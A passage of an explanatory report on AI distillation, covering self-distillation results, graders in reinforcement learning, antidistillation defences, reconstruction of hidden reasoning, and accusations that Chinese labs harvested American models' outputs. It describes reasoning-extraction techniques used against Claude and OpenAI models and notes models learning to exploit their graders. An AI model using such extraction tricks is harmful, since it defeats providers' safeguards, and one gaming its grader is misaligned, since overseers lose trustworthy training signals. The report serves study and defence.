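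The approach depends on the model using examples well. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42 percent of the time without examples and 100 percent with them. The researchers read 50 of the successful responses and found sound reasoning in all of them, so the model wasn't just copying. Its answers with examples also stayed closer to its normal output than those of a model fine-tuned on the examples, with a KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26.

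On science questions, the method beat supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by 4 points with a 7B model and 7 points with a 14B model. A 3B model did worse with the method than with SFT, apparently because it couldn't learn enough from the examples in its prompt. The advantage over SFT persisted with up to 128 attempts per problem, so the training had done more than make the model's existing answers more consistent.

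For anyone copying a closed model, the most relevant experiment used examples without reasoning traces. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, on medical questions:

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | 31.2 | 4,612 |
| SFT | 23.5 | 3,273 |
| Self-distillation | 43.7 | 4,180 |

SFT made the model's responses shorter and less accurate. With self-distillation, the model used the examples to improve its answers but kept its own way of reasoning. This suggests that answers alone can be more useful than earlier experiments with SFT implied, provided the student can already reason. The method did poorly at turning a model that doesn't write out its reasoning into one that does, so it can't replace a cold start for such a model. It also used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took about four times as long. Students sometimes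 began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, a habit they picked up from the version that saw the examples.

Cursor, which makes programming software, uses a related method for its Composer 2.5 model. According to Hugging Face, Cursor adds a hint about the desired behaviour to the prompt, then trains the model to respond without the hint as it does with it.

### What an outsider can use

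A company usually can't use ordinary on-policy distillation to copy a rival's closed model. The student and teacher must share a vocabulary, and the company needs the teacher's probability for every token the student writes. Leading closed reasoning models no longer return probabilities even for their own text. The method therefore suits a laboratory's own models and open ones, which anyone can run.

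Two methods partly get around this. Self-distillation from examples takes the probabilities from the student, so a closed model's text would be enough. GAD, which Microsoft Research published in 2025, trains a second model to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, then uses its output to reward the student for answers that could pass for the teacher's. This makes GAD a form of RL that needs only the teacher's text. However, an answer can pass for the teacher's because of its style, which is also what misled raters in 2023.

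A simpler option is to ask the closed model to grade the student's attempts. The developer then needs only a verdict or a score from the closed model, not its probabilities or reasoning traces.

### When a strong grader matters

Many tasks don't need a frontier model as a grader, because an answer key or a set of software tests is faster and more reliable than any model. DeepSeek used such checks to train R1's mathematics and programming skills. It avoided model graders for reasoning because it had found that the model being trained learned to exploit them in long RL runs.

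A model has to do the grading when there is no answer key, as with essays, research reports, or agent tasks that can succeed in many ways. Its occasional mistakes are not necessarily a problem. Suppose a grader passes 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones, and makes its errors at random. If $c$ is the chance that an attempt is right, its expected score is

$$0.9c + 0.2(1-c) = 0.2 + 0.7c$$

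Better attempts still score higher on average, so RL still improves the student, only more slowly. Systematic errors cause the trouble. If the same grader passes 95 percent of wrong answers that are confident and neatly laid out, those answers score better than right ones, and RL will teach the student to produce them. A strong grader is valuable mainly because it makes fewer systematic errors. It needs to make even fewer as training goes on, because RL keeps finding and reinforcing whatever scores well.

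To build a grader for helpfulness, DeepSeek had its own DeepSeek-V3 model compare pairs of answers four times each, in random order, then trained the grader on 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It used the grader to train R1 only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in stage 4, because more steps with this kind of grader could lead the model to exploit it. Over the whole stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, a similar test, but only from 78.1 to 79.8 on AIME. Models also grade AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, so some of the improvement may be in style.

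The example also shows that a useful grader needn't be a rival's best model, since DeepSeek got large gains on these tests using judgements from a model it already owned. It didn't test a stronger judge, so the result doesn't show how much more a frontier model would have added.

A grader also provides much less information than a teacher's text does. A run the size of R1-Zero's involves about 5.3 million attempts, so pass-or-fail grades provide at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. The dataset that trained R1's students contained about 4.3 billion tokens. A frontier grader can identify a student's good attempts, but the student has to produce them itself. If the grader also explains what went wrong or writes a better answer, it provides far more information, and the method begins to resemble imitation.

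### The dispute between Thompson and Lambert

In the summer of 2026, a public argument began over whether laboratories gain much in this way. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, published on 20 July in his business newsletter Stratechery, Thompson (2026) argued that copying had become more valuable as RL became more important. RL requires environments (sets of practice tasks with the software and graders needed to run them), which are expensive to build. In his view, Chinese laboratories can avoid building them from scratch and "simply use frontier labs models as teachers". He considers copying a big advantage, though not the whole reason for their success.

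Lambert replied that this is "not how distillation works". He doesn't believe Chinese labs use the strongest models, such as Anthropic's Fable, as teachers during RL. He argues that graders in RL are messy, so a better one wouldn't help very much, and that Fable would be too expensive to use at that scale. Anthropic has said that DeepSeek and others used its models in work resembling RL, but Lambert thinks the samples were too few to have a substantial effect.

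Lambert thinks copying helps mainly at the SFT stage, especially when a lab enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead. A rival could collect physics problems, buy a frontier model's answers and use them for a first round of SFT, but it would still have to produce and filter more data and do a lot of RL. Lambert expects copied text to matter less over time because RL now accounts for more of a model's final performance, and methods such as multi-teacher distillation add further steps.

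Lambert's argument about cost is weaker than it sounds, at least for short tasks. Thompson gives the price of Sol, an OpenAI model, as $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written. At those prices, grading a 6,000-token attempt with a 500-token reply would cost 4.5 cents, and grading all 5.3 million attempts in a run like R1-Zero's would cost about $240,000. By comparison, buying a million 6,000-token responses for SFT would cost $180,000. If the grader also wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning for each attempt, grading would cost about $1 million. That is a lot for a university but not for a company training a model with trillions of weights. Grading long agent tasks could cost many times more, so Lambert's objection is more persuasive there.

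Lambert and Thompson disagree partly about what a frontier model would be used for. Lambert is responding to a claim about teacher models during RL, while Thompson is mostly concerned with the expense of building environments. A frontier model could help build environments by writing practice problems and software tests, without grading any attempts itself. Each test only has to be written once and can then check any number of attempts at almost no cost.

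The Zyphra post agrees with Lambert that copied text has limited value. It lists the real difficulties of RL as getting varied environments that a model can't cheat, reducing the noise in the grader, and managing training on attempts from a slightly outdated copy of the model. It says laboratories have to develop these capabilities themselves. But if a frontier model can write good environments or grade more accurately, access to it would ease the first two difficulties. Thompson would then be right about the advantage, even if he is wrong about how laboratories get it.

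None of the three offers an experiment that would settle the question. A direct test would train the same student on the same tasks several times, changing only whether a frontier model or a weaker one did the grading or wrote the environments.

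## Does hiding a model's reasoning prevent others from copying it?

A frontier model can grade a rival's attempts without showing how it reasons, but a student model that imitates it learns only from the text it sees. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show users of their reasoning models an answer and a summary of the reasoning, but hide the trace. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) found that GPT-5.4 mini's summaries had a median length of about 592 tokens, and that its traces were typically about four times as long.

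Preventing imitation is only one reason to show a summary instead of a model's full reasoning. Summaries also shorten the wait for users, and a full trace may reveal confidential instructions or private information from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues say it isn't known whether companies designed the summaries to stop imitators.

Hiding the trace should still hinder an imitator a great deal, since students trained on bare answers learn very little. Adding the summaries can make the results worse. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers, its score on MATH-500 fell from 71.2 to 19.8 percent. A summary of the 17 × 24 calculation might read "I'll split this into two easier products and add them". A student that learns to write like this may announce the steps without carrying them out. Part of the drop probably came from badly formatted answers,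 because the Qwen model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 28.9 to zero.

### Making the visible text harder to learn from

Some researchers would rather show users the reasoning in a form that makes poor training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing which tokens the teacher writes. They take a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and make a second copy that is slightly worse at a chosen skill, such as mathematics. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the original does, training on that token should push a student in the wrong direction. The teacher then favours such tokens, provided it also finds them plausible. At a temperature of 1, its new probabilities are

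$$p_{\text{new}}(k) \propto p_{\text{teacher}}(k)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(k)} \qquad \Delta(k) = \frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(k) - \log p_{\text{original}}(k)}{\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the size of the change that made the copy worse and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher would write one token with probability 0.7 and another with 0.3, and $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The second token's weight rises to 0.3 × 2.72, or 0.82, so the teacher now writes it 54 percent of the time.

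Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7B model distilled from R1 as the teacher and a 3B Llama model as the student. The teacher still got 70 percent of the problems right, but training on its traces left the student worse than before. Making the teacher's token choices more random did the same damage only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20 percent.

The defence still makes the model worse for honest users. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that lowering the student's accuracy by 40 percent also lowers the teacher's by about 20 percent. Accuracy doesn't measure all of the damage. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes traces that switch between languages or contain meaningless fragments, even when the final answer is right.

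Another approach is to let the teacher reason normally and edit the trace before the user sees it. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to remove remarks such as "Hmm" and "Wait" and to put each intermediate conclusion before its working. A person can easily follow "17 × 24 is 408, because 340 and 68 make 408", but a student model that copies this order has to give the answer before working through the steps.

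The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on 17,000 traces, in either their original or edited form. The averages cover AIME 2024, MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond.

| Student | AIME, original | AIME, edited | Average, original | Average, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 15.0 | 8.8 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| 7B | 32.7 | 22.1 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 43.8 | 25.8 | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| 32B | 54.2 | 46.9 | 69.8 | 63.7 |

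Editing the traces added only about 4 percent to the computation. In a survey of 31 people, most found the edited traces about as informative as the originals, and they clearly preferred them to summaries. But editing gave only modest protection. If the 32B student started near 26.7 percent on AIME, the score of Alibaba's chat version, then training on the edited traces still gave it roughly three quarters of the improvement it would have gotten from the originals.

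Ma and colleagues got a much stronger effect by rewriting the teacher's traces in obscure technical language. This cut a 3B Llama student's score on school mathematics from 57.7 to 8.6 percent. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8 to 91.6 percent, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training didn't help the student.

This defence may have larger drawbacks for users than the paper's measurements suggest. A judge model rated the rewritten traces 3.83 out of 5 for quality, against 4.01 for the originals. But the researchers had told the rewriting model to make the text hard for non-specialists to follow, and they didn't ask people to read it. The rewriting model also had about 120 billion weights, far more than the 7B teacher it protected. When a 7B model did the rewriting, the student still reached 30.2 percent.

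Newer methods try to disturb the text less. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) targets only the few parts of a trace that matter most for training, and *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) relies on changes in style. According to the second paper, any defence of this kind still risks making the text less natural.

### Rebuilding the reasoning

An imitator can ignore spoiled reasoning and keep the answers. Closed models usually answer a mathematics question with a short worked solution, which another model can expand into a full reasoning trace. This trace doesn't have to match the hidden reasoning as long as a student model can learn from it.

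Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 mini's responses to 10,000 questions, which cost $173. They trained a 7B model to reconstruct reasoning traces, using examples from either R1 or its weakest student, a 1.5B model. The students in their test were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training text | MATH-500, Qwen | MATH-500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
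| none | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| Reconstructed traces (R1 examples) | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |
| Reconstructed traces (1.5B examples) | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |
| The 1.5B model's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |

Both students learned far more from reconstructed traces than from answers or summaries. But R1's own traces, which anyone can get, worked equally well for Qwen on JEEBench and better for Llama on both tests, so an imitator didn't necessarily need GPT-5.4 mini. The results with the 1.5B model are better evidence that GPT-5.4 mini contributed something. The 1.5B model's own traces lowered Qwen's JEEBench score to 19.7, but traces reconstructed with its help raised the score to 31.6. The difference probably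 came from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. In programming, reconstructed traces didn't raise either student above its starting score.

Even the summaries may be unnecessary. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, reconstructed reasoning traces from the visible answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. A 1.5B Qwen student trained on these traces gained 8.9 points more on school mathematics and 6.4 points more on MATH-500 than it did when trained on the answers alone. For four open teachers, whose real traces were available, students trained on reconstructed traces did better than students trained on the real ones in 10 of 12 comparisons in mathematics and science.

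Zhang and colleagues also found a few cases where reconstructed reasoning taught a student model better than the original. They suggest this is because real traces contain dead ends, whereas a model that already knows the answer writes a cleaner argument. Cleaner arguments may suit a small student working on fairly easy problems, but on harder ones, the false starts may teach a student to recover from its mistakes.

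How much a student gains depends heavily on the quality of the reconstructed traces. When Shen, Fu and colleagues applied Zhang and colleagues' method to a DeepSeek model's answers, their student scored 28.5 percent on school mathematics, barely above its starting point of 27.2. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) compared two ways of reconstructing traces for the same programming answers from an OpenAI model. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, a 9B Qwen student scored 3.7 percent with Zhang and colleagues' method and 59.2 percent with traces written in the style of its own model family.

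Wang also reports that the student learned slightly better from traces in the family style than from Claude Fable 5's real ones, scoring 68.3 versus 64.6. That difference is too small to rely on, because Wang trained each student only once, and the score of the one that learned from real traces fell from 66 to 34 percent during training before it recovered. Wang uses the paper to advertise a data service based on the method.

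### Defences after reinforcement learning

These studies all tested the student straight after fine-tuning, but a serious imitator would continue with RL. A defence that halves a student's success rate, from 20 to 10 percent, would still leave RL many successful attempts to reinforce. With 16 attempts per problem, the share of problems with at least one success would fall only from 97 to 81 percent.

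Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling by having a 0.5B Qwen model imitate a 1.5B teacher at several strengths of the defence, then training the student with RL. The scores are averages on GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH-500.

| Traces used for imitation | Teacher's loss of accuracy | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| ordinary | – | 38.0 | 40.6 |
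| low poisoning | 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| mild poisoning | 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| high poisoning | 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 |

Low and mild poisoning made a clear difference after imitation training but none after RL. High poisoning still hurt the student after RL, but it also ruined the teacher's own performance. The researchers conclude that tests without RL can give a false sense of security.

The table supports a weaker conclusion about this defence. RL alone took the student to 40.3 percent, so even ordinary traces added almost nothing, which left the defence almost nothing to protect. A 3B Llama model did benefit from imitation, reaching 27.9 percent after ordinary traces and RL, compared with 24.3 with RL alone and 22.3 after low poisoning and RL. Low poisoning had lowered its score by only 1.4 points straight after imitation, but the difference grew to 5.6 points after RL. Testing before RL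 can therefore make a defence look either weaker or stronger than it is. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the poisoned teacher may simply have been a worse teacher, and they doubt that any company would accept even a 10 percent loss of accuracy.

Their test of summaries casts more doubt on current practice. They summarised the reasoning traces of a 14B Qwen teacher, had a weak 3B model expand the summaries back into full traces, and trained the same Llama model on those.

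| Training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 40.7 | 17.3 | 14.8 |
| Full traces | 33.4 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Reconstructed traces | 24.0 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Full traces, then RL | 48.7 | 23.6 | 19.4 |
| Reconstructed traces, then RL | 36.7 | 22.5 | 21.0 |

After imitation alone, the student trained on reconstructed traces scored lower on every test than the one trained on full traces. After RL, it matched that student on the two harder tests but was still 12 points behind on GSM8K, where it also did worse than with RL alone. A second round of imitation and RL closed the GSM8K gap but left it about 2 points behind on the harder tests, so full traces may have some lasting advantage. The benefit of reconstructed traces came from the summaries' content, since traces that the 3B model wrote without seeing the summaries gave no improvement after RL. The summaries alone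 gave no improvement either.

Javaheri and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers. Outsiders can sometimes extract hidden traces from closed models, so the group had full traces from Claude and GPT-5 mini, but not Gemini, to compare with the reconstructed ones. After RL, the student trained on Claude's full traces scored 22.8 percent on Minerva Math and 18.6 percent on MATH-500. Students trained on reconstructed traces did about as well. The results for GPT-5 mini were similar.

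Hiding the trace therefore didn't stop this student from learning what it would have learned from the trace. But even after RL, training on Claude's full traces had no advantage over training on those of the open 14B Qwen model. As with R1 and GPT-5.4 mini, the experiment doesn't show that a student gained anything from a closed model that it couldn't have learned from an open one.

### Small students and easy problems

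The finding about RL comes from a single student model. When Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5 models, the scores after RL were the same whether the student had trained on full traces, on reconstructed traces or on no traces at all. Two other small models were too weak for the test to work. The students were also tiny, and none of the closed teachers was its maker's most capable model.

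The problems were also easy to reconstruct. One asks in how many orders someone can eat three apples, two oranges and two bananas. Claude's summary gives the whole solution:

$$\frac{7!}{3!\,2!\,2!} = \frac{5040}{24} = 210$$

Expanding a summary of a model's reasoning into a full trace takes little skill if the summary leaves little out. But on a research problem, a model may abandon several approaches before it finds one that works, and a short summary has to omit most of that. A weak model might then be unable to reconstruct the missing steps.

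Companies can also leave only so much out of an answer. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a mathematician who asks for a proof needs every step, and an imitator can ask for the same proof. A company can refuse to answer questions in a whole field, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity with Claude Fable 5, but honest users then lose those answers too. When the company does answer, the imitator sees the finished proof but not the failed attempts behind it. None of these experiments tests how much of a frontier model's skill at such problems a large student model could learn by studying finished solutions and practicing on its own.

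## What have laboratories been accused of taking from each other's models?

The published experiments mostly used small student models, but American companies say that Chinese laboratories have collected their models' outputs on a scale no university could match. Most public information about this comes from the companies making the accusations. They have published counts and descriptions of the requests their models received but not the logs, so outsiders can't check how many requests there were or who sent them. The strongest evidence comes from Chinese researchers who described in their own papers how they trained on American models' answers, though those projects were much smaller.

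### The accusations

The first suspicions concerned DeepSeek. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface in 2024. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

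In a memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories and of using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Mahmood, who later testified to the committee, cites the memo as a letter on "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". Also on 12 February, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly.

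Eleven days later, Anthropic gave far more detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's outputs. A news report carried by Euronext describes a letter to two senators, dated 10 June, in which Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of doing the same through almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives a much higher figure for Alibaba.

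| Accuser and date | Accused | Reported volume | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | – |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges | – |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | – |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million exchanges | 22 April to 5 June |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million exchanges | May to July |
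| OpenAI, September 2026 | Moonshot, in part | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users | 24 and 25 July |

The two figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the total for the five campaigns in the September report at nearly 200 million exchanges, of which Alibaba would account for about three quarters.

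A single training example may also span many exchanges, since a coding agent may send dozens of requests while it works on one task. At 50 requests per task, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 records of complete tasks, before anyone removed the bad ones.

Anthropic says it identified the three laboratories in February "with high confidence" from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and the infrastructure behind them. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their platforms. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic hasn't published it. Anthropic also has a stake in the accusation, because it competes with these laboratories and cites their conduct as a reason to restrict chip exports to China.

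Any count of one laboratory's requests depends on separating them from everyone else's, which is difficult partly because the requests come through resellers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so buyers there use these "transfer stations", which open thousands of accounts with false identities and sometimes with stolen cards or passwords. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests from laboratories with those of unrelated customers. According to Anthropic, some of the accounts that served Alibaba had also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

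OpenAI was more cautious in its September accusation. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the activity "consistent with" distillation. The company tied only a "core cluster" of it to people working for Moonshot and wasn't sure that all of it was connected. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and declined to provide any, "for security reasons".

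### What the collectors asked for

The accusations describe requests of several kinds, which would be useful at different stages of training:

| Material | Use in training | Laboratories accused |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, code and records of agent work | SFT | MiniMax, Moonshot |
| Reasoning traces, extracted or reconstructed | SFT | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba |
| Practice tasks and environments | RL | Alibaba |
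| Grades | RL | DeepSeek |

MiniMax's requests were mostly about programming and tool use. Anthropic says it caught this campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. It also says MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Moonshot's requests covered a wider range, including data analysis, images and agents that operate a computer.

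Several laboratories also tried to get the reasoning that Anthropic hides. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Zhang and colleagues later trained a small model to do much the same job, whereas DeepSeek used the frontier model itself.

Alibaba used a more direct method: its software added a fixed instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before answering. Alibaba then converted the saved text into SFT data for its Qwen models, according to Anthropic. Another laboratory, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different way of drawing out the reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Yet another asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages.

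The people OpenAI accused used a feature that can return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, so that a user's program can send it back with the next request and the model can continue from there. They copied the encrypted text into a new conversation and asked the model to write it out in plain language. OpenAI first saw the activity on 1 July and says it had stopped it by 28 July, when the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. It has since fixed the flaw, which it says other companies' models share.

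The number of requests in a campaign is a poor guide to its value unless one also knows what the model returned. OpenAI's figure of 16,000 prompts is far smaller than Anthropic's, but if each prompt yielded a full reasoning trace, two days of collection would have produced about as many examples as the 17,000 R1 traces that greatly improved a 32B Qwen model in mathematics.

Other requests had little to do with imitation. Anthropic says that some collectors wanted tens of thousands of distinct tasks for RL. Claude writes these tasks, but the student model has to solve them itself. Alibaba's staff also used Claude to help develop RL environments and the company's internal training software. This is closer to employing an engineer than to copying a model, and a ban on training with Claude's answers might not cover it.

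DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Lambert's doubts about the size of this effort are reasonable. Even if each of DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges had graded one attempt, they would have covered less than 3 percent of the attempts in a run like R1-Zero's. The exchanges could have been more useful as examples for training a separate grader, since DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness grader on 66,000 pairs of compared responses.

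If these descriptions are accurate, the collectors were relying on more than imitation. Wildeford says in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI also described attempts to recreate the whole training pipeline. A laboratory that asks a frontier model for tasks and grades is already running RL, or preparing to, and is using the model to make that training cheaper or better.

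### Other people's conversations

Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of feeding conversations between their own models and users into Claude, then training on Claude's responses. The conversations included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, many of whom had reached the Chinese models through services popular in the United States and Europe. Laboratories also bought records of conversations with Claude from resellers, who often saved them without telling their customers.

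Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot sometimes passed its users' requests to Claude, returned the answers as if they came from Kimi, and kept the exchanges for training. Real requests are valuable because they show what people want from a model, which invented prompts may not. The allegation also raises a second possible explanation for why Kimi K3 called itself Claude in July. The model may have learned the name from Claude's text, but if the testers' questions went through Moonshot's own service, Claude could have written some of the answers.

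### What Chinese researchers have published

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the Reuters article, describes three of the projects:

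- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.
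- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

The researchers in these cases named the teacher model themselves, so it is clear that Chinese companies and universities, including Alibaba, have trained models on the outputs of closed American ones. The cases don't establish that Alibaba sent Claude 151 million requests through false accounts, or that its leading models depend on text from American models. In the later projects, the teachers were also well behind the frontier, since GPT-4o was nearly two years old by February 2026.

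The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could hold back original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is practical because a team short of computing power can pay for a difficult answer once and use it repeatedly.

An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found similar work at institutions linked to the Chinese military. *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) reports that the researchers used American models to train small, specialised ones that could run on their own computers.

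### The replies

The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's June letter, and it didn't respond to Reuters in November. DeepSeek has given the fullest answer, but it addresses only the older charge about R1, not what Anthropic says it saw later. DeepSeek says in its paper that OpenAI's text got into the base model's pre-training data through ordinary web pages, and its researchers told the paper's reviewers in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models.

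Chinese officials have mostly defended distillation. China's Commerce Ministry has called it a neutral and common practice. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that some of the collection of model outputs might amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official interviewed by Reuters, the Chinese side replied that distillation was a standard technique and said it was open to acting in cases of actual theft, but promised nothing specific. Fudan University (2026) likewise objects that American companies are using a "widely accepted industry technique" as grounds for accusing China.

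The American companies agree that distillation is legitimate, and Anthropic says that laboratories routinely distil their own models. They object to laboratories distilling other companies' models secretly and without permission. AsiaOne points out that distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. A laboratory that breaks such terms has broken a contract, but it is harder to say whether it has also stolen intellectual property. Using stolen cards to open the accounts would be a crime whatever the laboratory did with the text.

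Critics also accuse the American companies of double standards. Computer Weekly notes that the companies complaining about distillation are themselves widely accused of taking the data they trained their models on. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Western developers also commonly train on Chinese models' outputs, and usually do so openly. Thinking Machines trained on QwQ's answers in its tests and has also used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Olmo learned from Chinese models too, as did Google DeepMind's experimental versions of Gemini 3 Flash. These cases differ from the alleged campaigns because anyone can download and run the Chinese models, so Western developers didn't need false accounts. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows people to use it to train other models. But these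 cases do support the Chinese claim that training on a competitor's outputs is normal practice.

### Washington's response

The White House took up the companies' complaints in April 2026, when a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, its senior technology official, accused China and other foreign actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to ASIS International, Kratsios warned that the resulting products could appear to match the originals on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, and that the copiers could deliberately remove safety measures. By May, both houses of Congress were working on legislation, including H.R. 8283 in the House. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also had begun to coordinate their defences through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

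In July, the US government accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable (CyberScoop, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). A summary in OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026) adds that the government believed Moonshot had used Fable's outputs to develop Kimi K3 and had trained on banned Nvidia chips. Anthropic's September report deals with older Claude models, except for one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class or the more restricted Mythos class.

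The strongest official statement came in September, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say DeepSeek used such data to train R1 and its base model, V3, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's own account. They also describe systems that switch to another supplier when one blocks them, and others that check the collected text for signs of tampering. These checks would counter defences that spoil a teacher's traces.

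The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but that doesn't mean it ordered them. The documents Reuters reviewed encourage companies to use distillation but contain no instruction to copy American models. The agencies also call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", so they are accusing the companies of relying on the copied data as well as taking it.

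The US government's main tool is still control of hardware. In June, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. On 16 November, the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions could make it harder for a laboratory to train on the text it has collected, or to run RL on its own, but they wouldn't stop anyone from buying the text.

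## How much of rival laboratories' progress comes from copying?

The campaigns that American companies describe were large, but the amount of data collected is a poor guide to how much it improved a model. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a February 2026 post on Interconnects, Lambert roughly estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Most went to MiniMax. Lambert thought this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. His team used 20 billion tokens of SFT data for Olmo 3, and he considered ten times as much reasonable.

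The table compares the estimate with figures for other collections of text. The figures for Alpaca, OpenThoughts and Tülu 3, an open dataset from 2024, come from Lambert's course on post-training.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Alpaca | about 10 million |
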